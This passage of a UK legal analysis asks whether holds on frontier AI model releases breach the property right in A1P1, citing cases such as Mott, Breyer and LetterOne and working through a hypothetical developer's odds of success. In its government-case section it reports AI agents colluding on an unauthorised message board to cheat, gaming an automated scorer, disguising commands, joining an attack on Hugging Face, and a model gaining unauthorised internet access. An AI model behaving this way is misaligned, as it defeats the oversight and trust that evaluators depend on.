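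The most convincing alternative is one the government already accepts for another company, as in *Bank Mellat*. Suppose two models get the same score on AISI's cyberattack test, but the Home Secretary orders one developer to wait six months and allows the other to sell its model with monitoring. The first developer could ask why monitoring is not enough for its model too, and the government would need a good reason for treating them differently.

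Mr Shvidler made a similar argument, that other businessmen with at least as much involvement in Russia had escaped sanctions. The Supreme Court replied that the Treasury had treated general sanctions as a sufficient response to the risk from other Iranian banks, but leaving a businessman off the sanctions list was no response at all. On this reasoning, a developer has to show that the government has judged a milder measure sufficient for a comparable model, not just that the Home Secretary has not yet dealt with a rival.

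The government can also treat businesses differently if it has a good reason. After the BSE ban, the government gave far more aid to farmers, slaughterhouses and carcass disposal companies than to the cattle-head businesses. The European Commission of Human Rights accepted this because the beef industry could not survive without the groups that received more. The Home Secretary may also respond to a complaint about a rival by holding back the rival's model, which is another reason for developers to be careful with such complaints.

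### Should the business have seen it coming?

The mussel company's August 2008 authorisation expressly excluded any area where the minister had banned seed fishing. The European Court of Human Rights said a commercial operator should assess its legal risks with special care. It thought the company should have known about a possible interruption since at least the EU court's ruling in December 2007, and arguably since 2004, when the European Commission took Ireland to court. The company bought its boat in May 2008, and the judges counted this against it.

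A frontier AI developer today can say that it spent its money when no UK law required a licence or allowed a hold. This is a good argument for a model that was already finished when the government announced legislation. The government might point to the committee reports of autumn 2026 as a warning. But they were a weaker warning than the formal legal action Ireland faced from 2004, because the reports are not binding and ministers had rejected Sobel's bill.

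The answer gets weaker as a bill goes through Parliament, and it doesn't help a developer that starts training a model after the Act is in force. By then, a careful developer would include a term in its customer contracts allowing for regulatory delay. One that promised a fixed launch date without such a term would seem to have taken a foreseeable risk, much as the mussel company did when it bought its boat.

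## Must the state compensate for a hold, and what could a court award?

A court may decide that a hold strikes a fair balance only if the state compensates the developer for some of its losses. In that case, the government can avoid a breach by paying. If the court finds a breach, it may order the state to pay damages, but it may also award none.

### When does a fair balance require payment?

A state that takes property normally has to pay for it. In *James v United Kingdom* (1986), landlords complained about a law that let their long leaseholders buy them out, sometimes for less than the market price. The Strasbourg court said taking property without paying an amount "reasonably related to its value" would normally be disproportionate. But it accepted that compensation could be below the market price when the state was pursuing economic reform or social justice, and the landlords lost.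 In *Holy Monasteries v Greece* (1994), it added that only exceptional circumstances could justify paying nothing.

Lord Justice Laws tried to explain in 2009 when a state may pay less than market value for property it takes. The case concerned compensation for shareholders in Northern Rock, a failing bank that the government had nationalised. Laws thought a state taking a single property for a limited local purpose would probably have to pay close to market value. He thought it had more freedom when the taking was a matter of "high politics", especially if full payment would defeat the policy.

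Occasionally even the market price is too little compensation. An Armenian family refused about €470 for farmland that the state wanted for a mine, although the offer was 15% above the land's estimated market value. The Strasbourg court ruled for the family in 2018 because the land was their main source of income and the Armenian courts had ignored that.

Owners are much less likely to receive compensation when the state only controls how they use their property. The UK Supreme Court's judgment on Mr Mott's salmon fishery described the case of Trailer and Marina, a company that owned a stretch of canal protected by law for its wildlife. Until the end of 2000, the conservation agency paid the company £19,000 a year not to develop fishing and boating there. Parliament then changed the law so that owners faced restrictions without payment. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2004 that the public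 was benefiting at the owners' expense, but it found no breach of the right to property.

A developer facing a hold starts in much the same position as the canal company. But the canal company challenged the legislation as a whole and did not argue that the restrictions placed an excessive burden on it in particular. A developer could make that argument against an order that names its model.

### Why the fisherman and the solar companies should have been paid

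Mr Mott succeeded with that kind of argument because the catch limits had almost wiped out his business and hurt him far more than they hurt the owners who fished as a hobby. The Environment Agency had not considered what the limits would do to his livelihood. It had also paid him and his co-tenant £30,000 in 2004, £30,000 in 2010 and £35,000 in 2011 not to fish. In 2012 it stopped paying and used a new power to limit catches instead.

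Even so, Lord Carnwath said that A1P1 "gives no general expectation of compensation" for environmental controls. He also said that courts should give weight to the view of an authority that has properly considered the burden on the owner. A Home Secretary who records a hold's probable cost to the developer, and explains why the state will not pay, would therefore be in a stronger position than the agency was.

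Lord Carnwath mentioned a Danish company that lost its case in 2008 after the state restricted its use of a peat bog without compensation. The company had not invested in production facilities for that bog and could extract plenty of peat elsewhere. An AI company that can sell its model in other countries would have a similar weakness in its claim. A start-up that has spent all its money on a model for British hospitals is in a position closer to Mr Mott's.

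The solar companies also won on fair balance. The Court of Appeal held in *Breyer* that if the department had to pay them about £200 million to save £1.6 billion, refusing to pay was unfair and disproportionate. The result would have been the same if their claims were worth only £100 million.

The department had made its position worse with its own assurances. On 20 October 2011, eleven days before it published the proposal, the Energy Secretary told the Commons that no government decision would undermine anybody's investment. The department's impact assessment then contained very little about existing businesses.

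An AI developer could use similar evidence of broken assurances or a careless assessment. The comparison between savings and losses would be harder to use, because a safety hold isn't meant to save money. The government would compare the developer's loss with the harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which judges can't easily value in money.

### The broadband company that LetterOne had to sell

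The most important recent case on compensation is the dispute over LetterOne's broadband company, Upp. LetterOne bought Upp for £100 in January 2021, before Upp had started operating. The bill that became the National Security and Investment Act was already before Parliament. Six weeks before the purchase, a senior official had told LetterOne that she "could not imagine" ministers reviewing the investment. LetterOne accepted on appeal that this remark gave it no legitimate expectation.

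LetterOne planned to invest a total of £400 million in Upp and sell it in 2028, expecting a return of 20% a year. It forecast that Upp's revenue would rise from £8 million in 2023 to £93 million in 2028. It had invested £143.7 million by the time it had to sell. After the government's order of December 2022, buyers knew the sale was forced. By August 2023 only Virgin Media O2 was still making a viable offer, and it bought Upp on 5 September for much less than LetterOne had invested.

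In the High Court, LetterOne asked for its whole loss beyond the sale price. In the Court of Appeal, it asked only for Upp's fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would have paid a seller under no pressure. It argued that paying this amount would not have weakened national security, because the danger came from Upp's owners and would end when they sold, whatever the price. LetterOne also pointed out that nobody had accused it of doing anything wrong.

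Mrs Justice Farbey rejected the claim in November 2024. She had "a great deal of sympathy" with the argument that the order was in substance a taking, but did not think she had to decide that. She thought that large investors could not be surprised to lose money on investments that threatened national security, and that LetterOne could reinvest what it received.

She also relied on section 30 of the Act, which lets ministers give financial assistance, with the Treasury's consent, after making an order. Ministers do not have to give any, but the section sets no upper limit, so the assistance could cover full compensation. They only have to tell the Commons if the total reaches £100 million. Ministers had refused LetterOne's request for aid in July 2023, and LetterOne had not challenged the refusal in court. LetterOne said the request was about funding Upp until the sale and was unrelated to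 the low price.

LetterOne lost again in the Court of Appeal, in *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). Lord Justice Singh accepted that there was "some force" in LetterOne's criticisms of Farbey's reasoning, so the court assessed proportionality afresh instead of relying on that reasoning. Singh thought the order was a control on who may own a sensitive company, but he was prepared to assume that it was a deprivation of property.

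LetterOne still failed, mainly because it had sold Upp on the open market, chosen the buyer from those the government would accept, and kept the money. Singh considered the price reasonably related to the value of the shares, even though LetterOne had been forced to sell at a bad time. He also gave Parliament and ministers wide discretion over compensation. Parliament had included compensation schemes in other laws, such as the 1977 law that nationalised aircraft and shipbuilding companies, but chose not to include one here. Section 30 was available in cases of hardship. No Strasbourg judgment required a state to make up the difference between a forced price and a fair one.

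Singh added that calculating a fair market value could be slow and interfere with protecting national security. This is less convincing than his other reasons, because both sides agreed that the High Court could work out the amount later. By then the sale would be complete and the danger gone.

### The appeal, and what it could mean for a hold

The UK Supreme Court gave LetterOne permission to appeal in March 2026 and heard the case on 10 November, but had not given judgment by early December. According to the court's *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2026), the question is whether the state may take property without ensuring that the owner recovers its market value, when ensuring this would not undermine the policy. Law360's *LetterOne Says UK Must Compensate It For Forced Sale* reports that LetterOne told the justices it had been unlawfully deprived of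 the market value of its business.

A victory for LetterOne would mainly help owners whose property the state takes, but an AI developer could also use LetterOne's argument. If the Home Secretary holds back a model for six months, compensating the developer doesn't make the model any more available to attackers. The government would probably reply that compensation undermines the policy, because a developer that expects it has less reason to make its model safe before launch.

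If LetterOne loses, a developer under a hold will find it very hard to argue that fairness requires payment, because it still owns its model, whereas LetterOne lost Upp for good. The developer could fairly point out that LetterOne was at least paid for Upp, while the state pays nothing for six lost months of sales. But the canal company also received nothing after the law changed.

The ControlAI draft contains nothing like section 30, so the government would lose one of the arguments it used successfully against LetterOne. A future AI Act could include a general power to help developers in hardship, or a narrower right to payment. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, for example, a council that detains suspect food must pay for any fall in the food's value if the council withdraws its notice or a magistrate refuses to condemn the food. An AI Act could similarly require payment to developers whose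 models turn out to be safe. A1P1 probably does not require this, since the Irish mussel company received nothing even though the final assessment found no reason to expect harm.

### What damages can a UK court award?

English law does not generally give a company damages just because a public body has acted unlawfully, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Lost renewables subsidies successfully claimed as human rights damages* (2013) explains. Section 8 of the Human Rights Act makes an exception for breaches of Convention rights, but only if the court considers damages necessary to give the claimant "just satisfaction". The court must consider any other remedy it is giving and take account of the Strasbourg court's approach. If a judge quashes a hold after three days, before any customer has left, the developer probably won't get damages as well.

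When courts award damages, they try to put the claimant in the position it would have been in without the breach. A 2011 note on Mondaq described such awards as rare, and Kingsley Napley's *In deep water* (2019) said much the same about awards for breaches of the right to property.

In *Infinis PLC v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2011), the High Court awarded damages to Infinis, a renewable energy company that Ofgem had wrongly refused to accredit. By then the company could no longer claim the subsidies it had missed. The damages came to more than £3 million, according to InforMEA, a United Nations website on environmental law, and the Court of Appeal upheld them in February 2013. The amount was fairly easy to justify because the rules had entitled Infinis to the subsidies. An AI developer's lost sales would be harder to quantify because they depend on what customers would have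 done.

Mr Mott's damages were also based on a simple comparison. In 2019 the High Court awarded him £187,278 for the 2012 to 2014 seasons, the difference between the value of his usual 600 fish a year and the value of the 23 to 30 the agency had allowed. The agency argued that it could lawfully have set a limit of 60 fish, which would have reduced the award to just over £10,000, and suggested doubling that if the judge thought it too little. The judge refused to put his "finger in the air" and guess what a lawful decision would have been. He also thought it unjust to let the agency design a better decision with hindsight and backdate it.

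This could help an AI developer a great deal. If a court ruled that a six-month hold was disproportionate, the Home Secretary might reply that three months would have been lawful. Under the reasoning in *Mott*, the court should not halve the damages based on a decision the Home Secretary never made.

Mr Mott received nothing for the 2015 to 2018 seasons because he had not challenged those limits in time. Kingsley Napley notes that a public authority's decisions remain lawful until a court finds otherwise. If the Home Secretary renews a six-month hold, the developer should therefore challenge the renewal as well as the original order. It normally has no more than three months to apply for judicial review, and a year to claim damages under the Human Rights Act.

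### Lost profits and Bank Mellat's settlement

In *Breyer*, the solar companies claimed their lost profits. Mr Justice Coulson held that they were entitled in principle to damages for the loss of their signed contracts and any goodwill connected with them. He did not accept that they had caused their own losses by abandoning projects, because the government had encouraged private companies to invest and take commercial risks.

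The Court of Appeal agreed that the companies' own decisions could not defeat every claim. But Lord Dyson called Coulson's ruling on damages "unexceptionable, but of little value", because each company would still have to prove at trial what the proposal had cost it. An AI developer that cancelled its UK launch after a warning from ministers would have the same problem. It would need documents from the time showing that it cancelled because of the warning, not because the model was late or too expensive to run.

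Bank Mellat claimed damages from the Treasury for being excluded from an entire market. The Court of Appeal removed the British subsidiary's losses from the claim, and the parties settled the rest on confidential terms in June 2019, nearly ten years after the Treasury's order. The case shows that such a claim can be serious enough for the government to settle, but it leaves open how a judge would have calculated the award.

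### How much of a developer's loss would count?

Suppose a British developer expects £50 million in UK revenue from a new model over six months, but a hold stops it from selling the model for that period. It avoids £20 million in computing and other costs, so it loses £30 million in profit. The table divides this loss by how far the developer's dealings with each group of customers had progressed.

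| Expected customers | Revenue | Costs avoided | Profit lost | Recoverable under *Breyer*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that had signed contracts for the new model | £10m | £4m | £6m | Yes, in principle |
| Businesses still negotiating | £15m | £6m | £9m | No |
| New monthly subscribers | £25m | £10m | £15m | No |

The rule against claiming future income reduces the claim from £30 million to £6 million. If some of the businesses with contracts use an older model in the meantime, and the developer makes £1 million profit from them, the claim falls to £5 million. That is a sixth of the lost profit and a tenth of the lost revenue.

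The developer might try to recover the full £30 million by relying on Mr Mott's award. His possession was a lease that gave him the right to fish, and his damages reflected what he would have earned from it. He received the value of fish he had not yet caught, and he did not need signed contracts with buyers. The developer could argue that its possession is the model, which would have earned £30 million.

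The government would answer that Mr Mott's lease entitled him to take the fish, but owning a model doesn't entitle anyone to customers. If the developer's argument worked, any company could avoid the rule on future income by basing its claim on its product rather than its goodwill. A UK court would probably accept this answer. But the cases on future income were mainly about what counts as a possession, and no court appears to have decided how to calculate damages when the state holds back a product the claimant owns.

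### What if Parliament imposes the hold?

Section 8 of the Human Rights Act allows damages only when a public authority has acted unlawfully. That rules out damages against Parliament, or against a regulator that merely enforces a ban written into an Act. In those cases the developer can ask only for a declaration of incompatibility, which would not compensate it for lost sales.

Even a declaration is difficult to get. The canal company asked for one and failed. In 2025 several large London landlords, including Grosvenor and Cadogan, challenged an Act that reduced what leaseholders must pay to extend their leases or buy their freeholds. The High Court dismissed their claim, according to the law firm Ashley Wilson.

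Damages become possible again if the Act leaves decisions to officials. If it gives the regulator 90 days to decide each application and the regulator takes nine months, a developer with a possession could claim damages for the extra six months. A developer could also challenge decisions made under a power to grant exemptions or financial assistance. Section 30 helps ministers defend the Act as a whole, but each refusal of aid could therefore lead to a separate court case.

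### What could Strasbourg add?

The Strasbourg court can order the UK to pay even if an Act of Parliament caused the breach. Before applying, a developer must try any UK remedy that could be effective, but in *Burden v United Kingdom* (2008) the court said that applicants did not have to seek a declaration of incompatibility. The developer now has four months to apply after the final UK decision or, if it has no effective UK remedy, after the event it complains about.

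The court can award very large sums. In 2014 it ordered Russia to pay the shareholders of the oil company Yukos about €1.87 billion, but Russia has not paid. The court is cautious, however, about awarding compensation for profits that a new business might have made, and it awarded Centro Europa 7 less than 0.5% of what the company claimed.

A Strasbourg case also takes much longer than a hold. The Irish mussel company got its judgment ten years after the fishing ban. An AI developer would have replaced its model long before then, perhaps several times, though it might still receive some money if it won.

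## How would a frontier AI developer's challenge to a UK hold fare?

Larkfield is a hypothetical American company that builds frontier AI models. It earns £300 million a year from the models it already sells in the UK. British businesses have signed contracts worth £40 million a year for its next model, and its sales team forecasts a further £120 million a year from customers who have not signed contracts. Larkfield sells through a London office that is part of the same company, so the company that owns the model also holds the contracts.

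This example also assumes a hypothetical Act, passed by Parliament in 2027, that lets a regulator hold back a named model for up to 90 days if AISI's tests show a material risk of serious cyberattacks. The regulator must hear from the developer first, give written reasons, and lift the hold early if the risk goes away. AISI finds that Larkfield's new model can break into well-defended networks with very little human help, and the regulator orders a hold for the full 90 days. Larkfield keeps selling its current models in the UK and launches the new one in the United States on time.

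No court has ruled on a hold like this, so the percentages given for Larkfield's prospects are rough predictions based on judgement.

### What would 90 days cost?

Multiplying each yearly figure by 90/365 gives the revenue at stake during the hold.

| Source of revenue | Per year | Over 90 days | Would a UK court count it as a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current models | £300m | £74.0m | No, because Larkfield still receives it |
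| Signed contracts for the new model | £40m | £9.9m | Yes, after deducting the costs Larkfield avoids |
| Further forecast sales of the new model | £120m | £29.6m | No, because it is future income |

Larkfield would say that the hold had cost it £39.5 million. Under *Breyer*, the solar subsidy case, a court would count only £9.9 million of that.

Damages would be lower still, because the £9.9 million is revenue. If Larkfield saves 40% of it in computing and other costs, the lost profit is £5.9 million. The loss may be smaller if each contract runs for a full year from the day the model arrives. The customers would then pay the same £40 million 90 days late, which at a discount rate of 10% a year would cost Larkfield about £0.9 million.

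The contracts could also make the loss much bigger. If they let customers leave when the model is more than 60 days late, and all of them leave, Larkfield loses the whole £40 million for the first year. The government could argue, though, that contracts customers were free to leave in this way were never worth that much.

### Larkfield's best case

Larkfield would start with how quickly its rivals catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models with downloadable weights take to match the best closed models, which are available only through their developers or the developers' partners. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, a gap about as long as a 90-day hold.

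The gap on the day a model's weights come out is more useful for estimating Larkfield's loss. It was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. For four other well-known open-weight models, Raschka gives 71, 95, 130 and 175 days. Suppose nobody can match Larkfield's new model when it goes on sale in America. If an open-weight rival catches up in 64 days, British customers can download the rival's model 26 days before they can buy Larkfield's. If it takes 175 days, Larkfield still has 85 days of its lead left when the UK hold ends.

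Rivals with closed models may be even closer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Larkfield's hold lasts more than twice as long. Fortune (2026) likewise described the risk that a developer that slows down will lose customers to a competitor with a more capable model. A hold on Larkfield alone does not slow those competitors, in Britain or abroad.

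Larkfield could also say that British customers now expect new models at once. Late releases had largely ended by 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that, across the whole period studied by the research organisation GovAI, 7% of models were released later in the UK than in the US or not released in the UK at all. But GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no such case among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

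On safety, Larkfield's best point is that a UK hold does not stop a criminal in another country from using the model against a British hospital. Its barrister would cite two similar statements from the government. When the government rejected proposals for an AI kill switch, the Cabinet Office said that blocking access would not prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026). In December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that no single country could deal with frontier AI by passing its own law (Nation.Cymru, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

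Larkfield could then propose a milder measure that the industry already uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The regulator could let Larkfield supply the model to the businesses that have signed contracts, check who uses it there, and continue to delay the public release. This would remove all of the £9.9 million loss, and the regulator would still hold back three quarters of the expected sales.

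But much of this evidence concerns a loss that A1P1 does not cover. A lead over rivals is valuable mainly because it attracts new customers, and a UK court would leave out the £29.6 million from those customers. Larkfield might still ask the court to count the lost lead when weighing the burden of the hold. But under the test that the Court of Appeal (2026) used in the school fees case, a court considers how severely the measure affects the claimant's rights. On a strict reading, the court should weigh the harm to Larkfield's contracts and ignore the harm to its competitive position. *Mott* allows a broader look at the owner's circumstances, but the salmon fisherman's livelihood in that case came directly from the fishing right that the state had restricted. A judge would probably mention Larkfield's lost lead but give it little weight.

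### The government's best case

The government would point to what frontier models have already done. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The government would no longer rely on a "theoretical possibility", as it did in the early years of BSE.

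The incident also helps explain why a regulator might need three months. Some agents tried to manipulate the automatic scorer, and others found a way to appear to run one command while running another. Greenblatt notes that the examples of this were easy to spot and that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Even so, AISI could reasonably say that it needs time to study how the model got a good safety score before relying on it.

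Larkfield could reasonably reply that a ban on public release would not have prevented the break-in. The agents attacked during testing, and the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI was using internally. METR and Redwood also did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, because their agreement with the company excluded that question. The government would reply that the attack shows what a model of this kind can do when given the opportunity, and that a launch would let thousands of customers give it one. It could also cite the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November. The Prime Minister described that attack as "AI-enabled", and some of the department's services were still offline a week later, according to Nation.Cymru.

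The government's other strong point is that developers delay their own models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and accepts that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September.

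Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. The company postponed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei called such delays "costly" (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mathur reports that the legislation Amodei proposes would let regulators block commercial releases that pose unacceptable risks.

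Larkfield will find it hard to persuade a judge that no reasonable regulator would impose a three-month delay when Larkfield's competitors are accepting delays of weeks or months for similar reasons. It could fairly object that a company delaying its own model chooses when to do so and can end the delay at any time. It could also point out that Amodei's proposed law would apply across the industry, so no company would fall behind because it alone had to wait. Amodei also calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although a 90-day hold on one release in one country is much more limited than the pause he means.

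The two sides would also disagree about how fast rivals catch up. Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones, so on his figures a 90-day hold uses up between a quarter and a half of an American developer's lead over them. Raschka's figure is much worse for Larkfield, at about three months, roughly the length of the hold. The estimates may be measuring different things, since Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The judge probably wouldn't have to choose between them, because on either estimate a short hold causes Larkfield a real loss, most of it future income.

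The objection about attackers abroad is more serious for the government. The government would answer that a hold makes it harder for people in Britain to misuse the model and keeps it out of British power stations and hospitals while AISI finishes its work. In the yacht case, the Supreme Court accepted a measure that would plausibly add to a combined effect, even though it could not achieve the aim alone. A judge would probably apply the same reasoning to Larkfield. But the court would also weigh the hold's limited benefit against the harm it causes, which gives Larkfield a better chance if the harm is large.

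### No UK presence

In a variation on this case, Larkfield has no London office, no signed contracts and none of its £300 million of UK revenue. It has never sold anything in Britain and planned to serve its first British customers from data centres in Nevada. It says the hold costs it the £29.6 million in forecast sales.

Larkfield would almost certainly lose at the start, because after *Dana Astra* a company with no business or assets in the UK is outside the UK's jurisdiction under the Convention. The High Court would not need to consider whether Larkfield had a possession, but if it considered the question, the forecast sales would not count as one. If Larkfield got past both obstacles, it would still have to show that the hold was disproportionate. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding that the sanctions on Dana Astra were proportionate in any case, even though they were open-ended.

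Larkfield has about a 2% chance of proving a breach of A1P1, and that chance depends on the Supreme Court or the Strasbourg court changing the law on jurisdiction.

The Act could still bind Larkfield. Parliament is already considering how far British law should reach foreign developers. Smith (2026) wrote in October, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that a government amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes the bill's new AI clause more narrowly, as a power to gather information after an incident in which someone loses oversight or control of an AI agent. Neither account describes a release hold. But if a later law imposed one on foreign companies, those without a UK business would have to obey it but could not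 rely on A1P1.

Enforcing such a law would be difficult. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that the most advanced models mostly come from firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's "jurisdictional reach". Larkfield could decide not to launch in Britain. Reynolds gave this risk as his reason for not forcing developers to submit their models for independent testing. A developer with no UK business therefore has very little legal protection, though it may have quite a lot of bargaining power.

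### UK business but no contracts for the new model

Larkfield now has its London office and its £300 million of UK revenue again, but the businesses that would have paid £40 million a year for the new model are still negotiating and have not signed contracts. Larkfield expects the same sales as before and loses the same £39.5 million, but under *Breyer* none of that counts as the loss of a possession.

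Jurisdiction is arguable. Larkfield has customers, staff and goodwill in Britain, but the government would say the hold affects none of these and only prevents Larkfield from adding to its business. In *Bank Mellat*, by contrast, the Treasury had cut the bank off from its existing business. A judge might avoid the point by assuming that Larkfield is within the jurisdiction and deciding the case on another ground.

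Without contracts, Larkfield would have to argue that the model itself is its possession. It owns the copyright in the code and keeps the weights secret, so it probably has a possession of some kind. The government would reply, citing the tobacco packaging case, that intellectual property has never included a right to sell. Here too the judge might assume that Larkfield is right and go straight to fair balance, as the Strasbourg court did with the Slovak businesses that closed during the pandemic.

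At that stage Larkfield's own accounts would count against it. It would receive £74.0 million from its current UK models during the hold, could sell the new model abroad, and would still own it afterwards. Larkfield would be better off than the Irish mussel farm, which lost a year's crop and still lost its case.

Larkfield's challenge might be a little stronger if existing customers left. Suppose a rival launches a stronger model in week three, and customers who pay Larkfield £30 million a year move to it because Larkfield has nothing new to offer. Larkfield could argue that the hold had damaged its established clientele, as in the case of the Dutch accountants. The government would answer that the customers were free to leave and did so because of the rival's model. Given the school fees case, the High Court would probably agree with the government unless the customers had broken their contracts.

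Larkfield has about a 5% chance of proving a breach. It might do better to look for a mistake in how the regulator made the order and bring an ordinary judicial review, where it would not have to show that it has a possession.

### Signed contracts for the new model

With the £40 million of contracts signed, Larkfield has a possession and a measurable loss. The hold prevents it from performing the contracts in Britain, which should also be enough to bring it within UK jurisdiction, although no court has decided this for a foreign software company. (If a separate British subsidiary held the contracts and paid 90% of the revenue to its American parent, the subsidiary's own claim would shrink from £9.9 million to just under £1 million.)

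A court would class the hold as a control on the use of property. The order would probably be lawful, because the invented Act sets a time limit, identifies the type of risk and gives Larkfield a chance to respond. The outcome would then depend on whether the hold strikes a fair balance between the public interest and Larkfield's property rights.

Larkfield's loss on the contracts is about 3% of its yearly revenue from current UK models, whereas Mr Mott lost at least 95% of the benefit of his fishing right. A court is therefore very unlikely to find the burden excessive merely because of its size. The date of the contracts also matters, because a fixed launch date promised after the Act came into force would look like a foreseeable risk, as the mussel company's boat did.

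Larkfield's best hope is its proposal to supply only the contract customers. These are a small number of known businesses, and AISI could monitor how they use the model. The government would have to explain why this would not be enough. It might say that hackers could steal a customer's login, or that an employee could misuse the model. It might also say that developers would rush to sign contracts before each test to get an exemption. The Court of Appeal found a similar worry compelling in the school fees case, where the Treasury feared that a fee threshold would encourage schools to keep their fees just below it. But the regulator could prevent such a rush by exempting only contracts that Larkfield had signed before it submitted the model to AISI.

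Larkfield has about a 15% chance of proving a breach, mostly because of that argument. Its chance of receiving any money is lower, perhaps 10%, because a court can find a breach and still decide that damages are unnecessary.

Larkfield would also have to move very quickly. The courts took about three months to rule on the solar proposal, and Larkfield's hold would be over by then. Larkfield could ask a judge to suspend the hold until the full hearing, but judges are reluctant to suspend a safety measure before they have heard all the evidence, particularly when the harm the regulator fears would be irreversible. A company in Larkfield's position might therefore gain more from a good meeting with the regulator in the first week than from a judgment that comes after the hold has ended.

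### Indefinite suspension of a model already on sale

Suppose instead that AISI finds the dangerous capability in a model that Larkfield already sells in Britain. The Act also lets the regulator suspend a service until it is satisfied that the risk is under control, with no maximum period. The suspended model brings in £150 million of Larkfield's £300 million a year, with £100 million coming from businesses on annual contracts and £50 million from monthly subscribers.

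The suspension costs Larkfield about £411,000 in revenue a day. Over the first 90 days it loses £37.0 million, of which £24.7 million is from the annual contracts and £12.3 million from subscribers. After the school fees case, a court would count the contracts but might not count the subscribers. If all the subscribers cancel because the product they paid for has gone, Larkfield has at least lost existing customers.

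Jurisdiction should be much easier to establish than in a case about a new product, because the regulator has stopped an existing business in Britain. The suspension also plainly interferes with possessions, and would at first count as a control of use. After a year or two, Larkfield could argue that the suspension had become "closer to deprivation", as the judge said of Mr Mott's catch limits, but the model would still be on sale in other countries.

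The government would have a strong case in the first few weeks. If AISI has just found that people can use a model to attack hospitals, a judge is unlikely to allow it back on sale while experts are still investigating. Larkfield's chances improve over time if it works to fix the fault. Suppose it does so in three weeks, gives AISI the new version, and hears nothing for five months. By then the suspension has cost it about £70 million in revenue, and the government can no longer use tests of the old version to justify the later months.

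Larkfield could separately argue that the suspension is not lawful because it has no end date. Centro Europa 7, the Italian television company, won because it could not foresee when the state would let it start broadcasting. A suspension that lasts until a regulator is "satisfied" has the same problem if the regulator never says what would satisfy it. The government could largely avoid this by publishing the tests the model must pass and reviewing the decision every month.

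Larkfield has about a 30% chance of proving a breach over the whole life of such a suspension. The chance is nearer 10% for a challenge in the first month and could exceed 50% after a year without a proper review. Even if Larkfield won, the court might find only the later part of the suspension unlawful, and Larkfield would then receive nothing for the early months.

### Predicted outcomes

The table assumes that the regulator follows the invented Act and has credible test results. All the outcomes are predictions.

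| Version | Within UK jurisdiction? | Possession and interference | Lawful and fairly balanced? | 90-day revenue a court would count | Chance of proving a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No UK presence | Almost certainly not | Court unlikely to reach the question | Court unlikely to reach the question | None | About 2% |
| UK business but no contracts for the new model | Arguable | Perhaps the model itself; control of use | Very probably | None | About 5% |
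| Signed contracts for the new model | Probably | The contracts; control of use | Probably | £9.9m | About 15% |
| Indefinite suspension of a model already on sale | Very probably | Contracts and probably goodwill; control of use | Probably at first, but less so without reviews | £24.7m, or £37.0m with subscribers | About 30% |

### What would change the answer?

Unequal treatment would help Larkfield most. If the regulator let a rival with the same test score sell its model under extra monitoring, Larkfield could rely on *Bank Mellat*. If Larkfield had signed contracts, its chance of winning would rise from 15% to about 50%. Without contracts, its chance would rise much less, because it would still have trouble showing that it had lost a possession. But it might win an ordinary judicial review on the same facts, on the ground that the regulator acted irrationally.

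Renewals would also help Larkfield's case. Three renewals would extend the hold to 360 days and increase the contract revenue at stake from £9.9 million to £39.5 million. Each renewal needs a current reason, and "AISI has not finished" becomes less convincing every time, though the length alone probably wouldn't decide the case. By the third renewal, Larkfield's chance of success might be about one in three.

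Parliament could weaken Larkfield's challenge by writing a 90-day wait for every new frontier model into the Act. Larkfield would not have been singled out, since its rivals would face the same wait. UK courts could not award damages, only a declaration of incompatibility, which Larkfield would have perhaps a 3% chance of getting. Developers might still prefer this kind of rule, because a delay that applies to everyone does less harm to any one company's lead.

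The regulator could protect itself more cheaply by exempting contracts that a developer signed before testing began. Larkfield could then complain only about forecast sales, and its chance of winning would drop from 15% to about 5%, while the public would still have to wait for the model. But the exemption would let a dangerous model into some businesses, so it would make little sense if AISI had found, for example, that the model tries to copy itself out of its customers' systems.

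US export controls could also remove most of the claim. GovAI found that they had caused Anthropic to withdraw the widely available Fable and the version of Mythos it offered to selected users. It suggested that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. If the US government stopped Larkfield from exporting its model for the same 90 days, the UK hold would have caused it no loss, however badly the British regulator had behaved.

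### Free release of downloadable weights

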